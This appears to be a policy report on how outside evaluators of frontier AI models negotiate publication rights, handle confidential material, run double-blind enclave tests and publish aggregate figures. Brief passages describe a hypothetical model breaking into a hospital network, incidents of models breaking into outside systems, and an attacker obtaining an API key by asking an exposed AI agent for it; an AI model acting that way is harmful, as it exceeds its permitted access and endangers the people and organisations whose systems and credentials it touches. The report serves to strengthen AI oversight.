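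In November, OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

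Apollo's terms are stricter about conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This reduces the risk of publishing an offhand remark that turns out to be wrong. But staff often know things that nobody has written down, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over whether the public learns them. As a safeguard, Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to attest and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

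Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. Differences in access are easier to defend than differences in publication rights, because examining training runs requires different records from examining test quality. Transluce, for example, can't share results about internal-only models with the public, according to thezvi, even though outsiders have no other way of learning about those models. Common publication rights would also stop a developer from playing evaluators off against one another.

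The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has tried to supply one with its AEF-1 standard. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. If confidential business information is removed at a developer's request, SecureBio says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also says if its access was inadequate. SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement next to the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context, and by correcting errors publicly.

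AEF-1 is closer to what readers need than OpenAI's published contract wording, but an evaluator's policy doesn't bind the developer. If an evaluator promises readers that it has editorial control and then signs a contract that requires the developer's written approval to publish, the developer can enforce the contract. The evaluator therefore has to write AEF-1's promises into each agreement or decline the work.

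The table compares how far each set of terms protected a conclusion that the developer might dislike.

| Terms | Could the developer remove an unwelcome conclusion? | What the evaluator could publish anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Yes, by refusing approval, if it came from an unreleased version | Research results from released versions, under one excerpt |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Yes, if it depended on non-public information | Parts that depended only on information now public |
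| Incident investigation by Wijk and colleagues, summer 2026 | Yes, if it contained non-public information | General scope and terms |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, from November 2026 | Not simply for being unfavourable, though it could remove supporting evidence | The effect of redactions, and any refusal to attest |
| SecureBio's policy under AEF-1 | No, if the contract matches the policy | Funding, conflicts of interest and whether redactions are material |

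### The exit clause

An exit clause makes it easier for a developer to agree to an evaluation. A company that has never admitted evaluators can't know what they will find, and it may accept the risk only if it can keep the result private. Charnock and colleagues therefore regard the clause as a possible way to encourage participation, provided that the evaluator can always disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. METR went further in its Frontier Risk Report by letting companies withdraw without public notice.

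When developers can block reports, the published reports no longer represent the reviews that took place. Suppose that evaluators complete ten reviews and find serious problems in four, and that developers block three of those four reports. Readers see seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems, and conclude that about 14% of reviews find them, when the true figure is 40%. If evaluators must announce every review, readers also know that three reports are missing and can work out that the figure is between 10% and 40%.

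Announcing each review also gives developers a reason to publish results that are only slightly bad, because readers will suspect the worst of a blocked report. As those developers publish, the reports that remain blocked are worse on average, so readers become more suspicious of them and the next developer has a stronger reason to publish. The effect is weaker in practice because some reports are blocked for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled product, and many readers won't notice that a report is missing. Announcing reviews also makes the exit clause less attractive to developers. Blocking a report publicly still protects a company's secrets but does much less for its reputation, which may be why it wanted the clause.

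The largest developers probably no longer need the option to withdraw. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 that it could not veto publication by METR, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because it is unfavourable. Both companies had publicly promised deep access and would have found it awkward to insist on a veto. A smaller or more secretive developer that has made no such promise might refuse to take part without the option to withdraw. METR's Frontier Risk Report doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows which of its four companies would have stayed away without that option.

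An evaluator may reasonably offer a limited exit clause to a developer taking part for the first time. The developer should have to use the clause before seeing any results, so that it can leave because of cost or a change of plans but not because of what the evaluators found. The public should learn that the review began and that the developer ended it. Serious findings should still go to the board or the government under the agreed exceptions. The clause should lapse after the first engagement.

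An evaluator must also watch for other terms that could let the developer prevent publication, such as a right to redact all non-public information or to withhold approval.

### Conflicts of interest and notes

Publication rights do little good if the evaluator is afraid to use them, and payment is the most obvious source of pressure. OpenAI offers to compensate all its evaluators, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the money. Even a fixed fee gives evaluators a reason to want to be invited back, so readers should know about any payment.

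Other ties may matter more than fees. Goodfire, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot, sells tools for examining the inner workings of AI models. thezvi relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A disclosure limited to fees would omit such an approach, so the agreement should also require both sides to disclose investments, acquisition talks and job offers.

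Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and auditors deal with personal ties by rotating evaluators between reviews or by requiring a cooling-off period before evaluators can work for a company they assessed. Charnock and colleagues suggest both for AI but acknowledge the drawbacks. New evaluators have to learn the developer's systems from scratch, and people may not take the job if it restricts their next one. The field is also so small that excluding everyone with past links to a developer would leave too few experts. Disclosing personal ties is therefore the minimum, and an organisation that can't rotate its evaluators can ask colleagues who don't work at the developer to check the findings.

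Letting the developer choose its evaluators can also create a conflict. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the research teams in its pilot and can choose which staff they speak to. A company has good reason to vet people who will see its secrets, but a general right of refusal would let it keep out its best-informed critics. The contract should let it reject someone only for a stated security reason or conflict of interest.

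The parties are likely to neglect the evaluator's notes, since nobody needs them until something goes wrong. The developer would like them destroyed because they contain its secrets, but the evaluator needs them to correct errors or defend findings that the developer disputes. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much developer control over notes can undermine an evaluator's independence, and they mention escrow, in which a third party holds the material, as one option. A neutral law firm could keep a sealed copy for two years and release it only for a correction, a dispute or a legal demand. The evaluator would delete everything else by an agreed date. A court could order disclosure of any copy that is kept, so the notes should leave out secrets that no finding depends on.

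### Exceptions to confidentiality

An agreement that doesn't name its exceptions may force an evaluator to choose between breaking a contract and staying silent about something dangerous. If evaluators find that a model has got into a hospital's network, the hospital needs to know that day, not after a ten-day review. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published have an exception for disclosures that a law or court requires, but none for imminent danger.

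A workable exception would define the danger, for example as a serious risk of death or major damage likely to occur before the normal process ends. It would let the evaluator give anyone who could prevent the harm the information they need to act. The evaluator should inform the developer at the same time, since the developer can often stop the danger fastest. The exception need not cover publication, because a warning to the hospital and a government agency will usually be enough and a public announcement might help attackers.

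Most serious findings are less urgent than this, and the risk is that the team responsible will ignore them. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements for taking such a finding further:

- With no formal procedure, which appears to have been the arrangement in METR's pilot at Anthropic, the developer relies on its existing processes. This makes taking part easy but leaves an ignored evaluator with nowhere to go.
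- A named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, can be made accountable for the response. That takes the finding beyond the team under review, but the employee may have reasons to play it down or too little power to act.
- The board or another oversight body can overrule managers. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Much depends on how independent the body is and whether it can compel action.
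- A government body may be able to investigate and order repairs. The prospect of direct reports to government also increases a developer's legal risk and may discourage it from volunteering.

Charnock and colleagues propose using the last three in turn, going to government only in exceptional cases such as possible breaches of the law or imminent threats to safety. In those cases, the evaluator would write a largely unredacted report for a government body. The agreement would name that body in advance, along with the threshold for reporting to it and the information that the report must still leave out.

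It is hard to define when a concern has become "unresolved", and an evaluator whose work has ended may not know whether the developer fixed anything. Deadlines would help with both problems. If the developer must report on a repair within 30 days and doesn't, the matter can go to the board without an argument about how serious it is.

Whistleblower protections are different because they cover individuals, including those who believe their own organisation is being too timid. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should be able to take reasonably held concerns about serious risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their employer. Contracts should preserve whatever rights the law gives them. Under OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, its confidentiality agreements with current and former employees do not override their right to make protected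 disclosures. Outside evaluators need the same exception in their contracts.

The developer's staff need protection as well, because an evaluation depends on their candour. thezvi reports that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and suggests that this could deter others. Employees shouldn't have to guess what they may tell an evaluator, so the developer should give them written permission to answer questions within the evaluation's scope and promise not to punish honest answers.

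No contract can override a valid court order, so a clause on compelled disclosure can only govern how the evaluator responds to one. Under OpenAI's wording, the party that receives the order must make diligent efforts to limit the disclosure and obtain confidential treatment or a protective order, which restricts who may see the material. It must also let the other party take part in the proceedings. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator notify the developer where the law permits. That qualification is necessary because some orders forbid notice. The clause should never require the evaluator to defy an order or pay for a long legal fight on the developer's behalf.

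### A model list of clauses

The clauses below could form the publication part of an agreement. The periods are suggestions, since there is no settled practice to copy.

1. **Scope and access.** A schedule lists the systems, records and staff that the evaluator may use. The developer answers further requests within five working days and gives a specific reason for any refusal.
2. **Facts that are always publishable.** The evaluator may publish the fact that the review took place, its purpose, scope and dates, the access it received and was refused, and these terms. If this would reveal an unreleased model, the evaluator waits until launch or a fixed date, whichever comes first.
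3. **Form of publication.** The evaluator publishes a detailed report by a fixed date, and every quarter if the review continues.
4. **Editorial control.** The evaluator decides what the report concludes and how it is worded. It keeps a record of the developer's comments that it accepts.
5. **Redaction.** The developer may ask for removals only in the categories listed in a schedule, and gives a written reason for each. It may not remove a finding because it is unfavourable. The evaluator may say whether a removal affects its conclusions.
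6. **Review period.** The developer has ten working days to correct facts and request redactions. If it does not reply, the evaluator may publish.
7. **Delay for repairs.** The evaluator withholds details that would help an attacker until the developer has fixed the flaw, for at most 90 days. The rest of the report appears on time.
8. **Disputes.** A referee whom both sides chose in advance rules on a disputed redaction within five working days. If there is no ruling by then, the evaluator publishes without the disputed detail and notes the disagreement.
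9. **Staff conversations.** The evaluator gives the developer a chance to confirm or correct information from staff. If the developer declines, the evaluator may say so. The developer does not punish staff for honest answers within the scope.
10. **Independence.** No payment depends on the findings. Both sides disclose fees, free services, investments, acquisition talks and job offers. Evaluators wait 12 months before working for the developer.
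11. **Notes.** A neutral third party holds a sealed copy of the notes behind the findings for two years. The evaluator deletes its other confidential notes within 30 days of publication.
12. **Legal protection.** The developer will not sue the evaluator for good-faith testing within the scope or for reporting through the agreed process.
13. **Exceptions.** Nothing in the agreement prevents a warning about imminent danger, escalation to the named board or government body, a disclosure protected by whistleblowing law, or compliance with a court order.
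14. **Early ending.** Either side may end the review. The evaluator may publish who ended it and when, and may report on work that it has already completed. A developer taking part for the first time may prevent that report only by leaving before it has seen any results.

A developer that takes part voluntarily will probably refuse some of these terms. The evaluator can compromise on the length of the review period or the amount of technical detail in the report, because readers can still judge what remains. It should insist most firmly on keeping the list of facts it can always publish and the exceptions to confidentiality. Without these, the public may never learn that the review took place, and an evaluator who discovers a danger may be unable to warn anyone.

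## Holding confidential material securely during an evaluation

A contract governs what an evaluator deliberately publishes, but it can't prevent accidental disclosures, such as an employee leaving a document open on a train. An evaluator can reduce this risk by holding less confidential material and controlling what it does hold.

### METR's confidentiality rules

In February 2026, METR described how it protects confidential information. Its policy sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted to a single project. The levels cover information about METR's relationships with developers, its policy work and its funding, as well as the models it tests. Under the strictest rules, only the researchers directly involved may have information about unreleased models, including what they can do, who made them and when METR is testing them.

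The sensitivity level appears as a prefix on documents and Slack channels, so staff don't have to remember it. They can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and they call the developer "playful-panda lab". That way, nobody has to judge each time who might be listening. Only researchers working on the evaluation can prompt the model or read its answers. They also use a secret copy of METR's testing code, presumably because colleagues could learn something about a model from the changes made for it.

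Restricting access in this way leaves fewer colleagues able to catch a mistake in the analysis. An evaluator can partly make up for this by adding a named reviewer to each project from the start, under the same restrictions as the rest of the team.

New staff receive one-to-one training that includes practice in answering questions a journalist or a friend at an AI company might ask. A colleague plays the questioner, and the policy supplies standard answers. Rehearsal is useful because someone who knows the rules well may still reveal something by hesitating or improvising.

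METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and holds a review after each one. Staff can flag possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel, and METR praises people who handle confidential information carefully. The log only works if people can report their own mistakes without much fear of punishment. METR gave no figures from the log, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules fail.

### Less obvious leaks

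Some of the leaks on METR's list can happen without anyone sharing a document or discussing a secret, such as when meeting-room displays show calendar entries. Codenames prevent these leaks if people also use them in calendars. A codename may not protect a conversation overheard through thin walls, since the results discussed may identify the model.

Truthful denials are harder to guard against. Suppose three companies are about to release models, and a reporter asks an evaluator whether it is testing each one. The evaluator says it isn't testing the first or the second, and declines to comment on the third. The reporter now has a good idea which model the evaluator is testing. The evaluator has to give the same answer to all three questions, even when a denial would be true and seem harmless.

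METR also warns staff about public prediction markets, where people bet on questions such as when a company will release its next model. A bet by someone with inside knowledge can move the price, and if other traders know whose account it is, they learn what that person believes. Avoiding only the questions on which one has inside knowledge can reveal which questions those are, just as selective denials can. A ban on all staff bets about AI companies and their models would be simpler.

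### Two security incidents at METR

METR backs these habits with technical controls. Staff can reach most services only from approved devices, and software monitors the logs for signs of a break-in. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks the design of an organisation's security controls on a particular date. But a theft took place the following month on a server these controls didn't cover.

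According to METR's August 2026 disclosure, a researcher with no access to sensitive material had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had built the server's app largely by prompting an AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login check. The server was open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got an API key, the credential that lets a program use a developer's models, by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits.

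METR was slow to notice partly because the developer had granted the credits for free, so there was no bill to cause alarm and no way to set a spending limit. METR's staff were also used to heavy usage and strange error messages, which are normal when testing unreleased models.

The key worked only on public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything else. Restricting access by project therefore limited the damage, because the poorly secured server belonged to someone who had no access to confidential material. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials or data on outside systems, required a security review before researchers put an app online, and added spending alerts where possible.

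The second incident, in May, came closer to exposing developers' secrets. After a tip-off, METR saw attackers using AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses. The attackers also tried stolen passwords and phished its staff. Around the same time, the bug in METR's transcript viewer left sensitive model output accessible in a database that should have held nothing more sensitive than unpublished results from public models.

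METR took nearly all of its public services offline while it investigated. After a few days, it restored the transcript viewer without noticing the bug. The attackers had probed the viewer in passing before the shutdown and didn't try it again. METR now keeps its public services on separate systems from its internal ones, so a similar mistake shouldn't expose internal data.

Restricting access by sensitivity didn't help here because the data was in a less protected database than it should have been. Evaluators should therefore search such databases regularly for material that doesn't belong there, particularly before connecting one to a public website.

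### What to tell developers after a breach

METR published its disclosure on 31 August, almost four months after the May attack and more than five months after its usage data could have shown the start of the March theft. That may be soon enough for the public, but a developer needs to know within a day or so, while it can still cancel a key or prepare for a leak. METR alerted the developer whose credits the thief was using. For the May incident, it did not mention warning the companies whose output was in the database, although several companies saw the post before publication and suggested minor wording changes.

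An intermediary should tell developers about exposed material even if it believes nobody took it. The intermediary may be wrong, and the developer may have its own evidence, such as an unusual login or a stolen passage for sale online. "We have no evidence of access" can mean that complete logs show no access or that there are no logs. METR gave its reasoning, which is much more useful. To get the sensitive transcripts, the attackers would have had to exploit the bug, work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them without causing a single error message, so theft was unlikely but not impossible.

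A first notice can be short. An evaluator in METR's position might write:

> On 9 May we learned that a bug had exposed one of our databases to the internet since 2 May. It contained 340 transcripts from your unreleased model, including its hidden reasoning, but no access keys. Our logs show no downloads, though they don't cover 2 and 3 May. We have closed the database and kept a copy of the logs. Please check whether any text from the attached list has appeared elsewhere. We will write again by noon tomorrow.

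The details are invented, but each gives the developer something to act on. An evaluator would be most tempted to leave out the gap in the logs. If several developers' material was exposed, each needs a separate notice, since they would learn from a shared one whose models the evaluator was testing. METR avoided this problem in its public account by describing categories of data without naming the companies.

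### Working on the developer's premises

Remote testing often requires a developer to expose access credentials over the internet, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so a weakness in the evaluator's security becomes a weakness in the developer's. If evaluators work in the developer's offices on the developer's laptops, the sensitive material can stay there, and an attacker can't steal it from the evaluator.

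Other fields already have ways to keep confidential material secure while outsiders inspect it. In American patent cases, experts may have to read a company's source code on a secured computer at the company's lawyers' offices, where they can't remove copies and someone logs each inspection. Banks must give European Central Bank inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems.

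Stricter rules about copies can let evaluators see more material. A developer that would never send out its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, might let an evaluator examine a random sample on site. Charnock and colleagues note that such material is mainly a concern when shared in bulk.

But leaving the records behind makes it harder to check a draft. Wijk and colleagues originally planned to spend only two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation. Charnock and colleagues explain that OpenAI agreed to further visits so the investigators could clear up questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. Evaluators should secure a right to return before they agree to leave the records behind.

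Working on site also gives evaluators new ways to learn secrets. They may overhear a conversation about an unrelated product, or staff may tell them more over lunch than they would in a formal interview. Separate rooms and automatically expiring accounts reduce this risk, but evaluators still remember what they saw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that people who review several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

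The arrangement can also weaken the evaluators' independence. A developer that owns the laptops can see which files the evaluators opened, and perhaps read their drafts. Some logging is reasonable, since it can reveal misuse, but the team under review shouldn't see which problems the evaluators are pursuing. The developer could restrict the logs to its security staff. The evaluators could examine records on the developer's laptops and write the report on their own laptops, copying over only notes that someone has screened for secrets under terms agreed beforehand.

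### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

Working on the developer's computers protects the developer's secrets but may expose the evaluator's. The developer can record any held-out questions that evaluators enter, whether they work on its computers or test the model over the internet. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, but it would need the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and few developers would hand over something so valuable.

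Evaluators have mostly relied on contracts and on developers' promises not to log their prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a technical alternative, which Google DeepMind had tried on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in two evaluations. In one, AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to test for content that would be harmful in Singapore.

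The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the software, called PySyft. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier trial in which Anthropic provided GPT-2, an open-source model from 2019, as a stand-in for its own model. The UK institute tested it on five public biology questions, so neither side risked exposing confidential material.

Both the trial and the pilot used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to look into. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that it destroys when the enclave shuts down. It can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint, so outsiders can check which software is running before they send anything confidential.

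Trask and colleagues set out the procedure as follows:

1. The developer prepares its model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its prompts and the code for its analysis.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each party asks for the signed fingerprint and compares it with the one it expects.
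4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real material over an encrypted connection. It may hide parts of its code from the other party, but a program checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
6. Each reviews the visible part of the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
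7. The enclave puts the prompts to the model and releases the results to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand.

In the pilot, the evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights. Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and assessed the responses to the AILuminate prompts.

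### What the evaluators still had to trust

An enclave is designed to stay private unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break into it. The evaluators had to trust the chip makers to protect the secret keys in their chips, and they had to trust low-level software that outsiders can't inspect. They also had to trust Google more than the general design requires, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and operated the service that signed and checked the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this last role increased the trust placed in Google. An independent organisation could take over that role in future tests.

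The check on hidden code was also incomplete. Rebuilding Gemini's software entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code could be neither inspected nor limited to approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also could not confirm that the enclave's operating system was unaltered by rebuilding it from its public source code, because the rebuild would not produce an identical copy.

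Isaac and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they say cryptography can verify that both sides' material stays private. The pilot was not secure against a determined effort by Google to steal the prompts. But a more ordinary danger is that prompts end up in a log and someone later trains a model on it without realising what it contains. The enclave makes that much less likely than a contract does.

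Because the weights were hidden, the evaluators also couldn't tell from the enclave alone whether they were testing the same model that customers use. An evaluator could check by putting the same non-secret questions to both the enclave's model and the public one, and asking for an explanation if the answers clearly differed.

In January, Brundage and colleagues had written that this method had been tried only on a small language model and needed to become much more efficient for frontier systems. The pilot went further by using a commercial model, but it ran on a single graphics processor. The largest models need many linked machines, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next. They put the extra computation at less than 5% and say that legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck.

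Even a cheap and fast enclave wouldn't replace work on the developer's premises. An enclave suits a fixed set of questions whose form both sides know in advance. Someone investigating an incident has to read logs, talk to staff and follow up on surprises, and can't write all the code for that beforehand.

### Why results still need review

The enclave sends results to the people the two sides chose, but it can't determine whether those results are safe to publish. AVERI received a model's responses to prompts about weapons and self-harm, which needed the same careful storage as any other hazardous transcript. Publishing a response could reveal the secret prompt that produced it, and if the model had been unreleased, even a score could have revealed that it existed. Trask and colleagues published their method without the model's scores.

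Withholding responses from the developer also makes errors harder to correct. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gave dangerous instructions in 12 of 400 answers. The developer will want to read the 12, since the evaluator may have misjudged some, but reading them would reveal the questions. The evaluator could disclose a few and stop using those questions, or ask a second institution to regrade all 12. The evaluator and developer should choose between these options before the test, when they decide who will receive the results.

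## Publishing combined figures about a small number of developers

An intermediary can publish combined figures to show how common a problem is without linking any company to a poor result. National statistics offices have published business data this way for decades and have rules for groups so small that a reader could work out a single company's figures.

In a hypothetical example, four developers called Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm report 40, 12, 6 and 2 critical safety incidents to an intermediary in 2026. The intermediary wants to publish the total of 60. Publishing the average of 15 would reveal just as much, since anyone who knows there are four developers can multiply it by four to get the total.

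### Working back to one developer

Birch knows that it reported 12 incidents, so the other three must have reported 48 between them. Alder therefore reported at most 48, only 20% above its true figure of 40. Birch can also set a lower limit, because the largest of the three must have reported at least 16. If the intermediary tells Birch that it ranks second, that limit rises to 24, since Cedar and Elm can't have reported more than 12 each. And if Birch knows from the news that Cedar and Elm have few customers, it will guess that Alder's figure is not far below 48.

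Birch's estimate is this close because Alder accounts for 67% of the total and Birch can subtract its own incidents, which make up most of the rest. Nobody else can estimate a rival's figure as closely. Alder can work out that its three rivals had 20 incidents between them, but that is 67% more than Birch's true figure. A journalist with no inside knowledge learns only that at least one of the four developers had 15 or more incidents.

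When all but one of the developers have announced their own scores, anyone can use a published mean to calculate the remaining score exactly. Suppose the intermediary gives the four developers' models the same test and publishes a mean score of 71. Alder, Birch and Cedar have already announced scores of 80, 74 and 68. The four scores must total 284, and the three public scores total 222, so Elm's model scored 62. Developers tend to announce good results, so a score revealed this way is likely to be one that its developer had a reason to withhold.

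Results with only two outcomes are at least as revealing. If the intermediary reports that three of the four models refused a dangerous request, the developer whose model complied learns that all its rivals' models refused. If the report says that all or none of the models refused, every reader learns each developer's result.

Competitors do try to work out whose figures are whose. Agri Stats, a US company, collected data on prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors and sold them detailed reports that replaced the names of companies and plants with numbers. The US government sued it in 2023. The complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2026), alleges that more than a dozen processors identified the companies behind the numbers. It says Tyson held regular meetings to do this, which it called the "naming process", and an employee of the turkey producer Butterball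 boasted of identifying companies "with 100% certainty". The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations. The reports gave separate figures for each plant, which are much easier to identify than a single total. But an AI developer that wants to know how far ahead its rivals are has at least as strong a motive to try.

### Rules from official statistics

Statistics offices use several rules to decide whether a combined figure is safe to publish. The simplest is a minimum number of contributors, commonly three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. The total in the invented example has four contributors, so it would pass, but Birch can still estimate Alder's figure closely.

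A dominance rule adds a limit on the share of the total that comes from the largest companies. Alder's 67% would pass a 70% limit on the largest company, but Alder and Birch's combined 87% would fail an 85% limit on the largest two. The result therefore depends on which limit is chosen. A company's share also doesn't show directly how well a rival could estimate its figure.

The p-percent rule measures that directly. The intermediary takes the total, subtracts the two largest contributions and compares what is left with the largest contribution. If the remainder is less than p% of the largest, the figure is unsafe. The calculation uses the two largest contributors because the second largest can always make the closest estimate of the largest, so if that estimate is poor enough, every other company's will be worse. In the invented case:

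60 − 40 − 12 = 8, and 8 ÷ 40 = 20%

The total is safe if p is 10 and unsafe if p is 25. If p is 20, it passes with nothing to spare.

Statistics offices often keep the value of p secret. Suppose the intermediary announces that it set p at 20. Birch already knows that the other three developers had 48 incidents in total, and now learns that Cedar and Elm together had at least 20% as many as Alder. So 48 is at least 1.2 times Alder's figure, which means Alder had at most 40 incidents, the true number. Before the announcement, Birch could only tell that Alder had at most 48. An intermediary can safely tell readers which kind of rule it used, but should not disclose p.

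All these rules assume that a rival knows only its own figure, which is often wrong in AI. The mean test score of 71 passes the p-percent rule easily, because the total of 284 minus the two highest scores leaves 130, which is 163% of Alder's 80. But the other three scores are public, so anyone can work out Elm's. An intermediary should first list the figures that are already public, subtract them and apply the rules to what remains. Here only Elm's score remains, which fails any minimum group size.

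Breaking a total down into categories creates further risks. Suppose the intermediary wants to publish this table of the 60 incidents.

| Type of incident | January to June | July to December | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model broke into an outside system | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Customer used a model to cause harm | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Safeguard stopped working | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| All | 27 | 33 | 60 |

All five break-ins in the second half of the year happened at Alder, so the intermediary decides to withhold that number. Readers can still recover it by subtracting the 7 break-ins in the first half from the year's total of 12. If the intermediary also withholds the 7, readers can subtract the other entries in the second-half column from its total (33 − 18 − 10 = 5). The intermediary therefore has to withhold four numbers to protect the 5: the 7 and the 5 itself, and the 6 and the 10 below them. Readers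 can then work out only that the missing number is between 0 and 12. Statisticians call the extra removals complementary suppression.

The intermediary would now be withholding four of the six detailed figures. It would do better to publish only the totals for each type and each half-year, provided those totals also pass the rules. Readers would lose the other two detailed figures but would get a table with no missing entries.

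Rounding helps less than people expect when the group is small. If the intermediary rounds the total to the nearest ten, "60" could mean anything from 55 to 64, and Birch's upper limit for Alder rises only from 48 to 52. With a mean, readers who know all the other scores can work out the remaining one to within the rounding error multiplied by the number of contributors. A mean of 71, rounded to the nearest whole number, puts Elm's score between 60 and 64. Unnecessary decimal places narrow the range and can also make a figure traceable. According to the complaint in the Federal Register, Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, so a number from an identified plant could be found again in other reports.

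A wide range protects much better. If the intermediary reports "50 to 99 incidents", Birch can conclude only that Alder had between 13 and 87. The intermediary should fix the boundaries of its ranges before it sees the data. Otherwise it could choose them to make the results look better, and developers would press it to do so.

Delaying publication makes the figures less useful to a company's rivals, although it makes the company no harder to identify. A rival gains little from learning what Alder's models did two generations ago. Delay also makes the figures less useful to the public, because data about models that nobody uses any more is a poor guide to present risk. Leading labs release models only about two months apart, so a year's delay is too long for most safety data. Three months would be a more reasonable limit.

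### When a contributor leaves

A figure that is safe by itself may become unsafe when the intermediary publishes another one. Suppose Elm withdraws after the mean score of 71 has been published, and the intermediary updates the page with the mean for the other three developers, 74. Four scores with a mean of 71 add up to 284, and three with a mean of 74 add up to 222. Readers can subtract to get Elm's score, 62, this time without knowing any other developer's score.

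If the other developers take a new test in the meantime, their scores will have changed and the subtraction gives only a rough answer. The danger is greatest when the intermediary revises an old figure, which it may do because a fair comparison between 2026 and 2027 should cover the same companies in both years. Once it has published the 2026 total for four developers, publishing the 2026 total for three of them reveals the fourth developer's figure. Publishing the percentage change for the three remaining companies has the same effect if readers also have those companies' 2027 total, because they can calculate the 2026 total from those two numbers.

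To avoid revealing a developer's figure when the membership changes, the intermediary can leave old figures unchanged and start a new series, although it would lose a year of comparison. It could also wait until two developers have joined or left, so that subtracting the old combined figure from the new one reveals only their combined effect. Each of the two could still calculate the other's figure.

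Rivals are likely to notice when a company stops contributing. Agri Stats listed contributors in its reports, and according to the complaint, after the pork processor Seaboard dropped out in 2017, an executive at its competitor Smithfield wrote to ask when Seaboard would be back. Even without a list, people at the remaining AI developers will often know who took part.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever a reader already knows, whereas the rules so far require the intermediary to guess. The intermediary adds random noise to a figure before publishing it, so that the published result would have been almost as likely if any one contributor's data had been different.

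More exactly, if two datasets differ only in one contributor's figure, the probability that the published result falls in any given set of possible results is at most e^ε times as high with either dataset as with the other. Here e is about 2.72, and ε (epsilon) is a number the publisher chooses, with smaller values giving stronger protection. At an ε of 1, no published result could be more than 2.72 times as likely if Elm had scored 62 as if it had scored zero. A rival who knew the other three scores exactly would therefore learn rather little about Elm's.

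The usual method for a mean takes three steps:

1. Work out how far one contributor could move the result. With four scores between 0 and 100, a single score could move the mean by up to 100 ÷ 4 = 25 points.
2. Divide that by ε to get the scale of the noise. At an ε of 1, the scale is 25 points.
3. Draw a random number from a Laplace distribution with that scale and add it to the mean. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides.

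Noise with a scale of 25 moves the published mean by 25 points on average. The shift exceeds 17 points half the time and 75 points one time in twenty. The true mean of 71 might appear as 40 or as 95, so readers would learn almost nothing from the published figure.

With 400 contributors, a hundred times as many, one score could move the mean by only 0.25 points. The same guarantee would then need only a hundredth of the noise, with a scale of 0.25, and the published mean would be within 0.75 points of the truth 95% of the time.

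An intermediary with four developers can't solve this problem by choosing a larger ε. Reducing the noise scale to one point would require an ε of 25, and the privacy guarantee would then allow a result to be 72 billion times as likely under one score as under another. Testing 100 models from each developer and counting them as 400 contributors doesn't help either, because one developer could still change 100 of the scores at once and move the mean by 25 points.

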